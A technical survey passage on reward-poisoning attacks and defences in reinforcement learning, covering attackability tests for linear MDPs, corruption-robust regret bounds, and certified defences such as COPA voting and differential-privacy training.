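The two-state example shows that an environment can resist an attack even if the learner has no special defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this observation into a test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each state-action pair, and both rewards and transitions are linear in these features:

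$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,P_h^{(i)}(s').$$

Here $h$ is the step within the episode, $\theta_h$ is a list of reward weights, and each $P_h^{(i)}$ is a probability distribution over next states. The optimal Q-values are therefore also linear in the features. An ordinary finite MDP is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

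Shared features restrict the attacker because rewards for one action also affect the learner's estimates for other actions. Suppose a one-step problem has a single feature, equal to 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, and a reward weight of 0.8. The target action then earns 0.4 and the alternative earns 0.8. A learner that fits a linear model to many unaltered rewards for the target action will infer a weight of 0.8, and therefore that the alternative is better. To make the alternative look worse, the attacker must also keep changing the rewards for the target action.

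The test searches for poisoned reward weights that give the target policy the largest possible margin $\varepsilon$, subject to three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the poisoned rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least $\varepsilon$.
- In those states, the poisoned reward for the target action equals the true one, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the target.
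- At each step of the episode, the Euclidean length of the list of poisoned weights is at most $\sqrt d$, the same limit that applies to the true weights.

This is a convex program, which standard software can solve. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that a sublinear attack exists against every no-regret learner (one whose average regret approaches zero) exactly when the largest margin $\varepsilon^*$ is positive. In that case, the regret argument above bounds how much the attacker must change the rewards. If $\varepsilon^*$ is zero, the attacker can at best produce a tie, which does not force the learner to choose the target.

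For a negative margin, the proof shows only that one no-regret learner resists, so a "robust" result does not guarantee that every other learner would. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. If a sublinear attack succeeded, the learner would visit the target states so often that its estimates there would approach the true values. Those estimates would provide poisoned weights with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the negative margin. The proof requires a stronger penalty in the least-squares fit than the standard version uses, and the modified algorithm has a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$.

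For the two-state example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a margin of −0.1 (0.5 minus 0.6). This value depends on keeping the poisoned rewards between 0 and 1. If only the length of the weights were limited, the rewards could be negative and the margin would be positive.

They also adapt the test to a per-step limit and derive the margin $2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$, where $\Delta_3$ is the upper threshold for Q-learning. For the machine at $\Delta=0.1$, this margin is about −0.012. But changing all three rewards by 0.1 gives maintenance a margin of 0.09. The formula applies to one particular attack, so a negative value does not show that all attacks fail.

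### How well the test predicts attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks and a small grid world called FrozenLake. They trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. The features differ between training runs, so the same task can come out as attackable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of each task and attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

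The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. In the grid world, the attack counted as successful if the agent never reached its goal. The researchers checked the agent's behaviour and whether the total cost flattened out, comparing it with a straight line fitted to the start of training. The table shows how often each result matched the prediction.

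| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions were right in 88% to 100% of cases, but they concern the learned features more than the tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment, which is usually non-linear. Poor features might also prevent an agent from learning anything well, including the attacker's policy. Comparing how well agents in the two classes learn without an attack would help distinguish this explanation from robustness. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures of success are imperfect. For example, the check on the car's behaviour uses only its average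 position.

The test is less reliable when the margin is close to zero. In artificial linear MDPs with margins within 0.1 of zero, adding noise to the reward weights reduced the test's accuracy from 98% to 60%, while accuracy on clear cases stayed at 98% or above. Noise in the transitions never changed the result, but even a little noise in the features often did. This matters in practice because the features of a real task have to be learned.

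The main theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the environment. For an attacker who doesn't, the paper gives a procedure with a total cost of order $T^{3/4}$ under additional assumptions. If this procedure reports that an environment is not attackable, that means only that it didn't find an attack of the kind it looks for, and another attack might still work.

Even an exact result applies only to the chosen target policy. The test requires the target action to be strictly best in every state that the target policy visits, so an attacker who would accept a similar policy may succeed where the test predicts failure. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of acceptable policies that visit the same states. Policies that visit different states need separate tests.

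## Planning and learning from corrupted rewards

A learner that expects false rewards can defend itself in two ways. If it has a complete reward table that an attacker has already altered, it can use what it knows about the attacker to infer which true rewards are plausible, and so guarantee a minimum return. If it collects rewards as it goes, it can bound its regret by exploring in a way that keeps the damage proportional to the amount of corruption.

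### Inferring the true rewards from a poisoned table

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows the transition probabilities but sees only poisoned rewards $\hat r$. They assume that the attacker made the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that puts the target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. The agent can identify the target policy because it is the optimal policy for $\hat r$. The agent still does not know the true rewards, but the assumption rules out most candidates.

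An attacker who wants to change as little as possible stops once every rival policy is at least $\varepsilon$ behind. Only the rivals that end up exactly $\varepsilon$ behind can have required any change. Let $\Theta$ be the set of pairs $(s,a)$ for which this is true of the policy that always takes $a$ in $s$ and otherwise follows the target. Write $\mu^\dagger$ for the visits of the target policy and $\mu^\dagger_{s,a}$ for those of this rival. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the plausible true rewards are exactly

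$$r=\hat r+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\mu^\dagger_{s,a}-\mu^\dagger\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0.$$

Each term undoes part of the attack by raising one rival relative to the target. The agent does not know the numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, and they can be arbitrarily large. If a policy's visits had a negative inner product with one of the differences in brackets, its true return could therefore be as low as one likes. The agent has to avoid such policies, which leads to a linear program:

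$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu}\quad&\langle\mu,\hat r\rangle\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\langle\mu^\dagger_{s,a}-\mu^\dagger,\;\mu\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for every }(s,a)\in\Theta,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu$ must also satisfy the usual flow constraints. Under these constraints the worst case is $\alpha=0$, so the true return is at least the poisoned return, which the agent can calculate. The program always has a solution, and no other policy has a higher floor over the plausible rewards.

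Suppose an attacker wants the owner to always maintain the machine, with a margin of 0.1 in the return. The smallest change sets the rewards to 0.937 for running, 0.869 for maintaining and −0.006 for a broken machine. Maintaining then appears worth 8.689 and running 8.589. An owner who trusts the table maintains the machine and earns 8. The linear program requires the owner to run a working machine at least 52% of the time, and the resulting policy earns 8.635 under every plausible reward function, including the true one.

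This floor has a price. Always running guarantees 8.589, only 0.046 less, and would have earned 9.174.

The calculation is simpler when actions do not affect transitions. In a one-state example with seven actions, the true rewards of three actions are 10, 9 and 3, and the attacker changes them to 7, 7 and 8 so that the worst of the three looks best. The agent observes two actions exactly one point below the top action and treats both as possibly altered. It must not choose the top action more often than either of these, so it chooses each of the three with equal probability and receives an average reward of 7.33 instead of 3. When actions do not affect transitions, the defence leaves at most about half of the loss that the attack would otherwise cause, plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence can guarantee a smaller fraction. When actions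 do affect transitions, the defence can earn less than the attacker's target policy under some plausible rewards.

### The chain example

The paper's main example is a chain of four states, where the agent moves left or right but ends up in a random state 10% of the time. The reward per visit is −2.5 in the first state, 0.5 in each of the two middle states and −0.5 in the last. The best policy stays in the middle, and the attacker wants the agent always to go right. The scores below are returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$.

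| Rewards used for scoring | Best true policy | Target policy | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Poisoned | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The paper's caption swaps the target policy's two scores. The table must be right, because the attack makes the target policy the best one under the poisoned rewards. The defence differs from the target only in the third state, where it goes left 94% of the time. This raises the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, still far below 0.34.

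### If the attacker behaves differently

The floor depends on the assumption about the attacker. If the attacker on the machine raises only the reward for maintaining, to 0.927, maintenance again has a margin of 0.1, but the change is about a third larger than necessary. The owner computes the same defence, since it depends only on the visits, and again earns 8.635. This is less than the poisoned return, which is now 9.220, so the floor no longer holds.

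In a 2023 version of the paper, Banihashem and colleagues examine other ways of measuring the attacker's effort. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, the agent can still compute the best defence efficiently. If the agent knows only that the attacker minimizes some $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$, it can still guarantee a floor, for example by avoiding the target action in every state, but finding the best defence is NP-hard. Some problems have no floor if the attacker minimizes only the largest single change, and no problem has one if the attacker could be using any measure of effort.

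The agent must also guess the margin. If it assumes that the attacker would use at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3, the agent concludes that the rewards are unaltered and adopts the target policy. On the machine, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the length of the attacker's change only from 0.094 to 0.108. But an agent that suspects every margin would, given the machine's true rewards, wrongly suspect that an attacker had promoted running, and would earn 8.635 instead of 9.174.

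In tests on a navigation task with 9 states and a grid world with 18, the defence clearly outperformed the target policy whenever the assumed limit on the margin was high enough. Random noise added to the reward table after the attack reduced performance more than noise added before it, because the defence looks for alternatives that score exactly $\varepsilon$ below the target policy, and later noise changes that gap. A wider tolerance helped with noise but can wrongly flag actions when there is none.

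Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the attacker adjust its margin over $T$ rounds while the agent adjusts its assumption about that margin. If the agent has $D$ settings to choose from, a standard algorithm for repeated choices keeps its regret to order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$, whereas defences that ignore the structure of the attack can have regret proportional to $T$. Regret is measured against the best fixed setting of the same defence, which may itself do badly. The agent must also observe its policy's true score after every round, so the method needs some feedback that the attacker cannot falsify.

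### Why ordinary exploration fails

An agent that learns online has no table to analyse, but it can keep testing its beliefs. Ordinary learners stop testing too early. Suppose one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0.5, and the learner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times it has tried the action. If an adversary replaces the better action's first 110 or so rewards with 0, the learner almost never returns to that action in a million rounds. A corruption budget $C$ of about 110 has caused a regret of nearly 500,000.

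A learner that knows $C$ can fix this by adding $C/n$ to the score. False rewards that total at most $C$ cannot move an average of $n$ rewards by more than $C/n$, so the better action's score never falls below its true value. However, the learner takes longer to reject bad actions. The extra term adds up to about $C\ln T$ over all visits to one state-action pair, and to order $SAC$ over $S$ states and $A$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, reach a regret of order $\sqrt{SAT}+SAC$ over $T$ episodes with a known $C$, and prove a lower bound of the same form.

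### From multiplying by C to adding it

The corruption budget is rarely known in advance. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several copies of a learner, each with a different tolerance for corruption. The more tolerant copies learn slowly but can correct the mistakes of the faster ones. If we ignore the dependence on problem size, the regret is of order $C\sqrt T+C^2$, where $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes.

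Part of the difficulty comes from corrupted transitions. If the adversary can change only the rewards, algorithms that allow arbitrary rewards in every episode have regret of order $\sqrt T$, measured by the altered rewards. Switching to the true rewards changes the learner's total and the best policy's total by at most $C$ each, so the regret is at most of order $\sqrt T+2C$. The learner does not need to know $C$.

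No comparable shortcut exists for transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a result by Wang and colleagues, who found that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HT}$ when the adversary picks new transitions in every episode of $H$ steps and regret is measured against a class that includes policies with memory. With $S = 10$ states, $A = 10$ actions and $H = 10$ steps, that is ten billion times $\sqrt T$. Good results are therefore possible only when the corruption of transitions is limited.

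*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* measures the corruption of rewards, $C^r$, separately from that of transitions, $C^p$, and has regret of order

$$\sqrt T+(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r).$$

This is linear in the corruption when only the rewards are corrupted. The algorithm never permanently rejects a policy. It tries policies that appear bad less often, in random order and over increasingly long periods, so early corruption loses its influence. Because it treats every policy as a separate option, it is far too slow to run on large problems.

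Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T+C$ when both rewards and transitions are corrupted, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is the total corruption. The algorithm achieves this without needing $C$ as an input. It runs several copies of a learner, where copy $i$ is designed for $C$ up to $2^i$. The first copy is designed for $C$ up to about $\sqrt T$, since a smaller limit would not improve the bound. In each episode, the algorithm picks a copy at random, with probabilities of roughly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A copy is exposed to corruption roughly in proportion to how often it runs. Since each copy is designed for twice as much total corruption as the previous one but runs half as often, all the copies need about the same protection.

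The algorithm then compares the copies' rewards, scaled up to account for how often each copy ran. If a less tolerant copy falls behind a more tolerant one by more than corruption within its assumed budget could cause, its assumption must be wrong. The algorithm then drops the least tolerant copy and restarts the rest. For a million episodes and a true $C$ of 5,000, it might drop the copies that assume 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. A copy with a wrong assumption can stay as long as it performs well.

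The additive bound follows from the starting point. The first copy whose assumption is correct runs in a fraction of about $\sqrt T/C$ of the episodes. Comparing its rewards with those of the others leaves an uncertainty of order

$$\sqrt{T\cdot\frac{C}{\sqrt T}}=\sqrt{C\sqrt T}\le\frac{C+\sqrt T}{2}.$$

The table shows what each form of regret bound gives for a million episodes with returns between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and the size of the problem. Regret can't exceed one million here, so any larger bound is uninformative.

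| Bound | $C=100$ | $C=1{,}000$ | $C=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C\sqrt T+C^2$ | 110,000 | over a million | over a million |
| $\sqrt T+C^2$ | 11,000 | over a million | over a million |
| $\sqrt{CT}$ | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| $\sqrt T+C$ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

### The unavoidable loss

No learner can remove the term linear in $C$. Suppose that one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and that the adversary sets every reward to 0 for the first $C$ rounds. Those rounds don't show the learner which action is better, so however it chooses, and even if it knows $C$, it loses at least $C/2$ on average in one of the two possible cases.

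*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ grows only logarithmically with $T$ and shrinks as the smallest action gap grows. This bound must be for regret in the altered rewards, because the example above shows that it cannot hold for regret in the true ones. Converting it to regret in the true rewards adds a term of order $C$, which the bound appears to avoid.

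### When the adversary sees the action first

In their bound, Wei and colleagues measure corruption by the largest change to any state-action pair in each episode, whether or not the learner visits that pair. The previous section counted only changes to rewards that the learner received, which makes the same attack look much smaller.

For example, an attacker can make a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ settle on maintenance by lowering the reward for running the machine to 0.86, which requires changing only about $\sqrt T$ rewards. The true regret then grows in proportion to $T$. Therefore, if $C$ counts only the changes the learner observes, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\sqrt T+C$ for every unknown $C$. If $C$ also counts the false reward for running in episodes when the owner maintains the machine, it grows with $T$ and the guarantee is still possible.

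*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) handles an unknown corruption budget by choosing a tolerance $\bar C$ in advance. It studies corrupted transitions with known rewards. The regret is of order $\sqrt T+\bar C$ if the true corruption stays within the tolerance, and there is no useful guarantee if it does not. A tolerance of about $\sqrt T$ keeps the regret at order $\sqrt T$, the same as without corruption. A larger tolerance protects against more corruption but weakens the guarantee even if no attack comes.

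### Large state spaces

With many states, a learner has to generalize from features, so one false reward can distort its estimates for many actions. Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of the standard linear algorithms can have regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$. Their own methods, whose regret bounds have an additive $C$ term, were too slow to use for linear MDPs.

Later algorithms give less weight to samples from unfamiliar situations, because a false reward can distort the fit much more when there are few similar samples to offset it. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), these algorithms reached the optimal regret order $d\sqrt T+dC$ in 2022 for linear contextual bandits, which are one-step problems with $d$ features and a changing set of actions. Ye and colleagues extend the weighting to learned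 models of the transitions.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, consider a harder one-step problem, in which the true rewards also change from round to round and the adversary corrupts them after seeing the action. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action, to make up for the rounds in which the action was not taken. An adversary can exploit this by corrupting rewards only when the learner takes a rare action. If the learner takes an action with probability 1%, the division multiplies any corruption of its reward by 100.

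For $K$ actions and a known $C$, Di and Gu prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$. Up to logarithmic factors, the first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound for corruption. The best earlier bound was of order $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. With 100 features, a thousand actions and a million rounds, the first term is about 26,000 in the new bound and a million in the earlier one.

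The bounds are weaker for more general function classes. In the bound from *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), $C$ still multiplies $T$ under the square root, although the algorithm needs only a standard regression routine.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data to check a suspicious reward. In *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) let an adversary alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records. They show that in a linear MDP with $d$ features, no algorithm can avoid a worst-case loss of order $d\epsilon$, even if the adversary changes only rewards.

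The proof uses a problem with one good action among many. Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 state-action pairs equally, and only one of them gives a reward, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. About 0.05% of the records then contain a reward. An adversary who can alter 0.1% of the data can usually erase all of these rewards, leaving the learner no way to identify the good action. Because the agent could repeat that action for the rest of the episode, a learner that fails to identify it loses expected reward at every step.

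Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that an offline learner, unlike an online one, cannot adapt to an unknown $\epsilon$, so someone has to decide how much of the data to distrust.

For corrupted transitions, Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\kappa}}+\frac{C}{n\,\kappa},$$

leaving out the episode length and the size of the model class. Here $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\kappa$ measures how evenly the data cover the possible situations. Their lower bound matches the second term up to a factor of the episode length. In the linear case $\kappa$ is of order $1/d$, so corrupting a constant fraction of the data again costs about $d\epsilon$. More data reduces the first term but not the second if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

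*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same model of corruption to datasets of human comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The important factor in this setting is how well the data cover the differences between the compared trajectories.

### Budgets and per-step limits

A budget works well when the adversary attacks for a while and then stops. If the adversary can change every reward by a constant amount, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and a regret bound of order $\sqrt T+C$ no longer guarantees that the learner improves. The per-step threshold for Q-learning from the previous section, which is 0.0059 for the machine, applies however long the attack lasts.

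The table compares the two for a million starts of the machine, each lasting ten steps on average. It leaves out constants in the regret bound.

| Corruption | $C$ | Regret bound | Per-step certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rewards changed by 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | None while the changes last |
| Every reward changed by up to 0.005 | 50,000 | 51,000 | Learner settles on running |
| Every reward changed by up to 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | None, and an attack can succeed |

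In the second row, the regret bound allows an average loss of 0.05 per start indefinitely, while the certificate shows that the loss eventually disappears. In the third row, always maintaining the machine would lead to a loss of 1.174 million. The regret bound is barely below that, and multiplying it by three, for the machine's three state-action pairs, would put it well above.

The certificate depends on the true action gap, which a learner with false rewards cannot see, but the learner can check the gap it observes. If no reward is off by more than $\Delta$ and the observed gap is above $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, the action that looks best is the best. For fixed changes to the machine's rewards, this check is sure to succeed for $\Delta$ up to about 0.0053. An owner who knows the transition probabilities can use the exact distance between the two sets of visits instead. The observed gap then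 needs to be only $2\Delta$, and it is certain to be that large for changes up to 0.029.

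## Certificates for policies trained on poisoned data

*COPA* gives numerical guarantees for a particular policy trained on a fixed dataset of trajectories, each recording the states, actions and rewards of one episode. Wu and colleagues let an attacker add, delete or replace a limited number of trajectories. They calculate how many such changes the policy's action in a given state can withstand, and a lower bound on the policy's return that holds however the attacker uses a given number of changes. Regret and loss bounds do not provide these figures, because they show how damage grows with corruption only up to unknown constants and relative to an unknown optimal policy.

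The attacker may write anything into an altered trajectory, so reward poisoning is the special case in which the attacker changes only the rewards. The certificates limit the number of altered records but not the size of each change, so COPA's guarantee does not cover an attacker who shifts every reward in the dataset by 0.001, even if the shift is harmless. The action-gap certificate instead lets every reward change by a small amount.

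### A vote among separately trained policies

COPA first divides the trajectories into $u$ parts using a hash function, a fixed calculation on each trajectory's contents. For video games, the function adds up the pixel values of every frame and takes the remainder after division by $u$. A trajectory's assignment does not depend on the rest of the dataset, so adding or deleting one affects only one part. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the new one may go into a different part, which would affect both parts.

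An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a separate policy, called a subpolicy, on each part. In every state the subpolicies vote, and the combined policy takes the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions breaks ties.

An attacker who makes $K$ changes can influence at most $K$ subpolicies. At worst, each of them moves its vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If action $a$ wins with $n_a$ votes, it keeps winning after any number of changes up to

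$$\overline K=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{a'\ne a}\big(n_{a'}+\mathbf 1[a'<a]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbf 1[a'<a]$ is 1 if $a'$ would win a tie against $a$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 50 subpolicies control a car, and that 30 vote to brake, 14 to keep the same speed and 6 to accelerate. Ties go to the action listed first. The formula gives $\overline K=(30-14)/2=8$. If eight votes move from braking to keeping the same speed, the count is 22 to 22 and the car still brakes. If a ninth moves, the count is 21 to 23 and the car no longer brakes. The certificate therefore covers eight added or deleted trajectories, or four replaced ones. Wu and colleagues prove that no larger number is safe for every learning algorithm. With 50 subpolicies, $\overline K$ cannot exceed 25, however large the dataset is.

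Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that voting certificates do not require clean training data, because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions. If an attacker has already made up to eight changes and the vote is 30 to 14 to 6 in favor of braking, training on the original data would also have produced a policy that brakes.

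### Adding votes from earlier states

Some states are much more vulnerable than others. In Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, a wrong move matters most when the ball is about to reach the paddle. The subpolicies may also disagree most in such states. COPA can therefore add up their votes from the last $W$ states, which assumes that a good action usually stays good for several steps.

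Wu and colleagues give an example with six subpolicies and two actions. In the current state the vote is 3 to 3, so the first action wins only by the tie rule, and one change can overturn it. If the policy instead sums the votes over the last seven states, the first action wins 36 to 6. An attacker who reverses all the votes of a subpolicy that chose the first action in all seven states shifts the margin by 14. Two such reversals reduce the margin from 30 to 2, and a third makes the second action win, so the policy tolerates two changes.

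A variant picks the window length at each step to maximize the average margin. In the same example, it tolerates only one change, because an attacker who controls two subpolicies can also change which window the variant picks.

Temporal aggregation helps less when the situation has really changed. In the example, three of the six subpolicies vote to switch actions, but the votes from earlier time steps outweigh theirs.

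### Bounding the return

One changed action leads to different states, where the attacker may be able to change further actions. To bound the return, Wu and colleagues search through all the trajectories that $K$ changes could produce. In each state they compute the set of actions that could win the vote. An attacker can give action $a$ at most $K$ extra votes and must take enough from its rivals to bring all of them below it. For the simple vote, $a$ can win exactly when

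$$\sum_{a'}\max\big\{n_{a'}-n_a-K+\mathbf 1[a'<a],\,0\big\}\le K.$$

In the car example, nine changes can make the car keep its speed, but making it accelerate takes 13.

The search begins with $K=0$, where there is only one trajectory and its return is the lower bound. It then raises $K$ to the next value at which a new action becomes possible in some visited state, follows the new branches to the end, and takes the lowest return found as the new bound. For votes over several states, computing the smallest correct set of possible actions is NP-complete, so the search uses a larger set that is quick to compute. The bound remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

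The floor can be pessimistic even for the simple vote, because the search treats each state separately. Suppose five subpolicies vote 3 to 2 in three successive states. One change can reverse any one of these votes, but perhaps no subpolicy is in the majority all three times. The search still allows the attacker to reverse all three votes with one change. A rectangular uncertainty set is too conservative for the same reason.

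The search also requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the possible next states, but the floor would then hold only with some probability.

An engineer with a trained policy and a trustworthy test environment can measure the policy's return directly, even if the training data was poisoned. The certified lower bound on return is useful for judging, before retraining, how much harm altered data could do.

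### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on Breakout, Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road), and Highway (a driving simulation). The table shows results for 50 subpolicies trained by deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning. Returns are for unpoisoned data, and the last two columns give the average of $\overline K$ over all steps.

| Task | Return, one ordinary policy | Return, simple vote | Return, vote over four states | Tolerable changes, simple vote | Tolerable changes, vote over four states |
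|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Freeway does best because moving forward is right at most steps, so the subpolicies usually agree. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes often. In Highway, the simple vote switched actions on 56% of steps, while the vote over four states switched on only 26%, which helps explain why adding older votes halved the return. It is uncertain how much the simple vote lowered the return in Breakout, because the ordinary policy's return had a standard deviation of 117 between episodes.

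Using more parts helps. For Freeway, going from 30 to 50 parts raised the average from 9.9 to 16.8. Still, even the maximum of 25 changes is only 0.02% of the dataset's 121,892 trajectories.

The search for lower bounds on return was feasible only for short episodes of 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and 30 in Highway. Without poisoning, the simple vote had returns of 4, 2 and 28.3 in these episodes, and the lower bounds for poisoned data start from these values.

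### Certificates from noise in training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each record by adding noise during training. Their method relies on differential privacy. A random training procedure $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible policies,

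$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Researchers developed this definition to stop published results from revealing much about any one person in the data. It also limits what an attacker can achieve by altering one record. If $\delta=0$, altering $r$ records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$.

At each training step, the procedure draws a random batch of data and computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy. It shortens the gradient if its length exceeds a set limit $C$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The shortening limits each record's influence, and the noise masks the influence that remains. A record can be one step of a trajectory or, with a modified procedure, a whole trajectory.

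A floor on the return follows in one line. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and $b$, and let $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ now refer to all the altered records together. Write $X$ for the return of a randomly trained policy without poisoning and $\tilde X$ for its return with poisoning, with averages $J$ and $\tilde J$. An average is the area under the curve of $\Pr[X>t]$, so

$$J=\int_0^b\Pr[X>t]\,dt\le\int_0^b\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\tilde X>t]+\delta\big)\,dt=e^{\varepsilon}\tilde J+b\delta,$$

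and therefore $\tilde J\ge e^{-\varepsilon}(J-b\delta)$. If $\delta=0$ and each altered trajectory adds 0.01 to $\varepsilon$, the policy keeps at least half its average return after 69 alterations, but only 14% after 200.

The action certificate uses the share of training runs whose policies choose each action. Let $p_1$ be the share for the most common action and $p_2$ the share for the runner-up. With $\delta=0$, poisoning can reduce $p_1$ to $e^{-\varepsilon}p_1$ at worst and raise $p_2$ to $e^{\varepsilon}p_2$. The most common action therefore stays ahead if

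$$\varepsilon<\tfrac12\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this allows 109 alterations at 0.01 each.

In practice Liu and colleagues rely mainly on Rényi differential privacy, a variant that more tightly tracks how privacy losses accumulate over many training steps. On Freeway with $\sigma=2$, deep Q-learning tolerated an average of 58.7 altered trajectories under the Rényi variant but only 0.7 under the standard definition.

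### Certified and measured returns

Unlike COPA, the noise method can handle continuous actions. Liu and colleagues tested it on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, with a dataset of 2,000 trajectories. In some trajectories, they either replaced the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1 or reversed their signs. On clean data, ordinary training gave a return of 96.5 and training with $\sigma=2$ gave 87.0. The table shows the returns from noisy training on poisoned data.

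| False rewards | Trajectories altered | Average return | Lowest return in 150 runs | Certified floor on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random | 20% | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed | 10% | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed | 20% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

The certified lower bound on return is 56% of the clean return at 10% poisoning and 27% at 20%. The measured returns are far higher, but they do not show that the bound is loose, because neither attack was tailored to the defence and neither changed the states or actions, which the certificate also covers.

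For Freeway and Breakout, Liu and colleagues compared their method with COPA's simple vote, choosing noise levels that gave similar returns on clean data. These are the results for deep Q-learning and altered trajectories:

| Task and method | Clean return | Average tolerable changes | Maximum tolerable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway, noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
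| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout, noise | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The noise method is clearly better on Freeway. On Breakout it does much better in the safest states but only slightly better on average.

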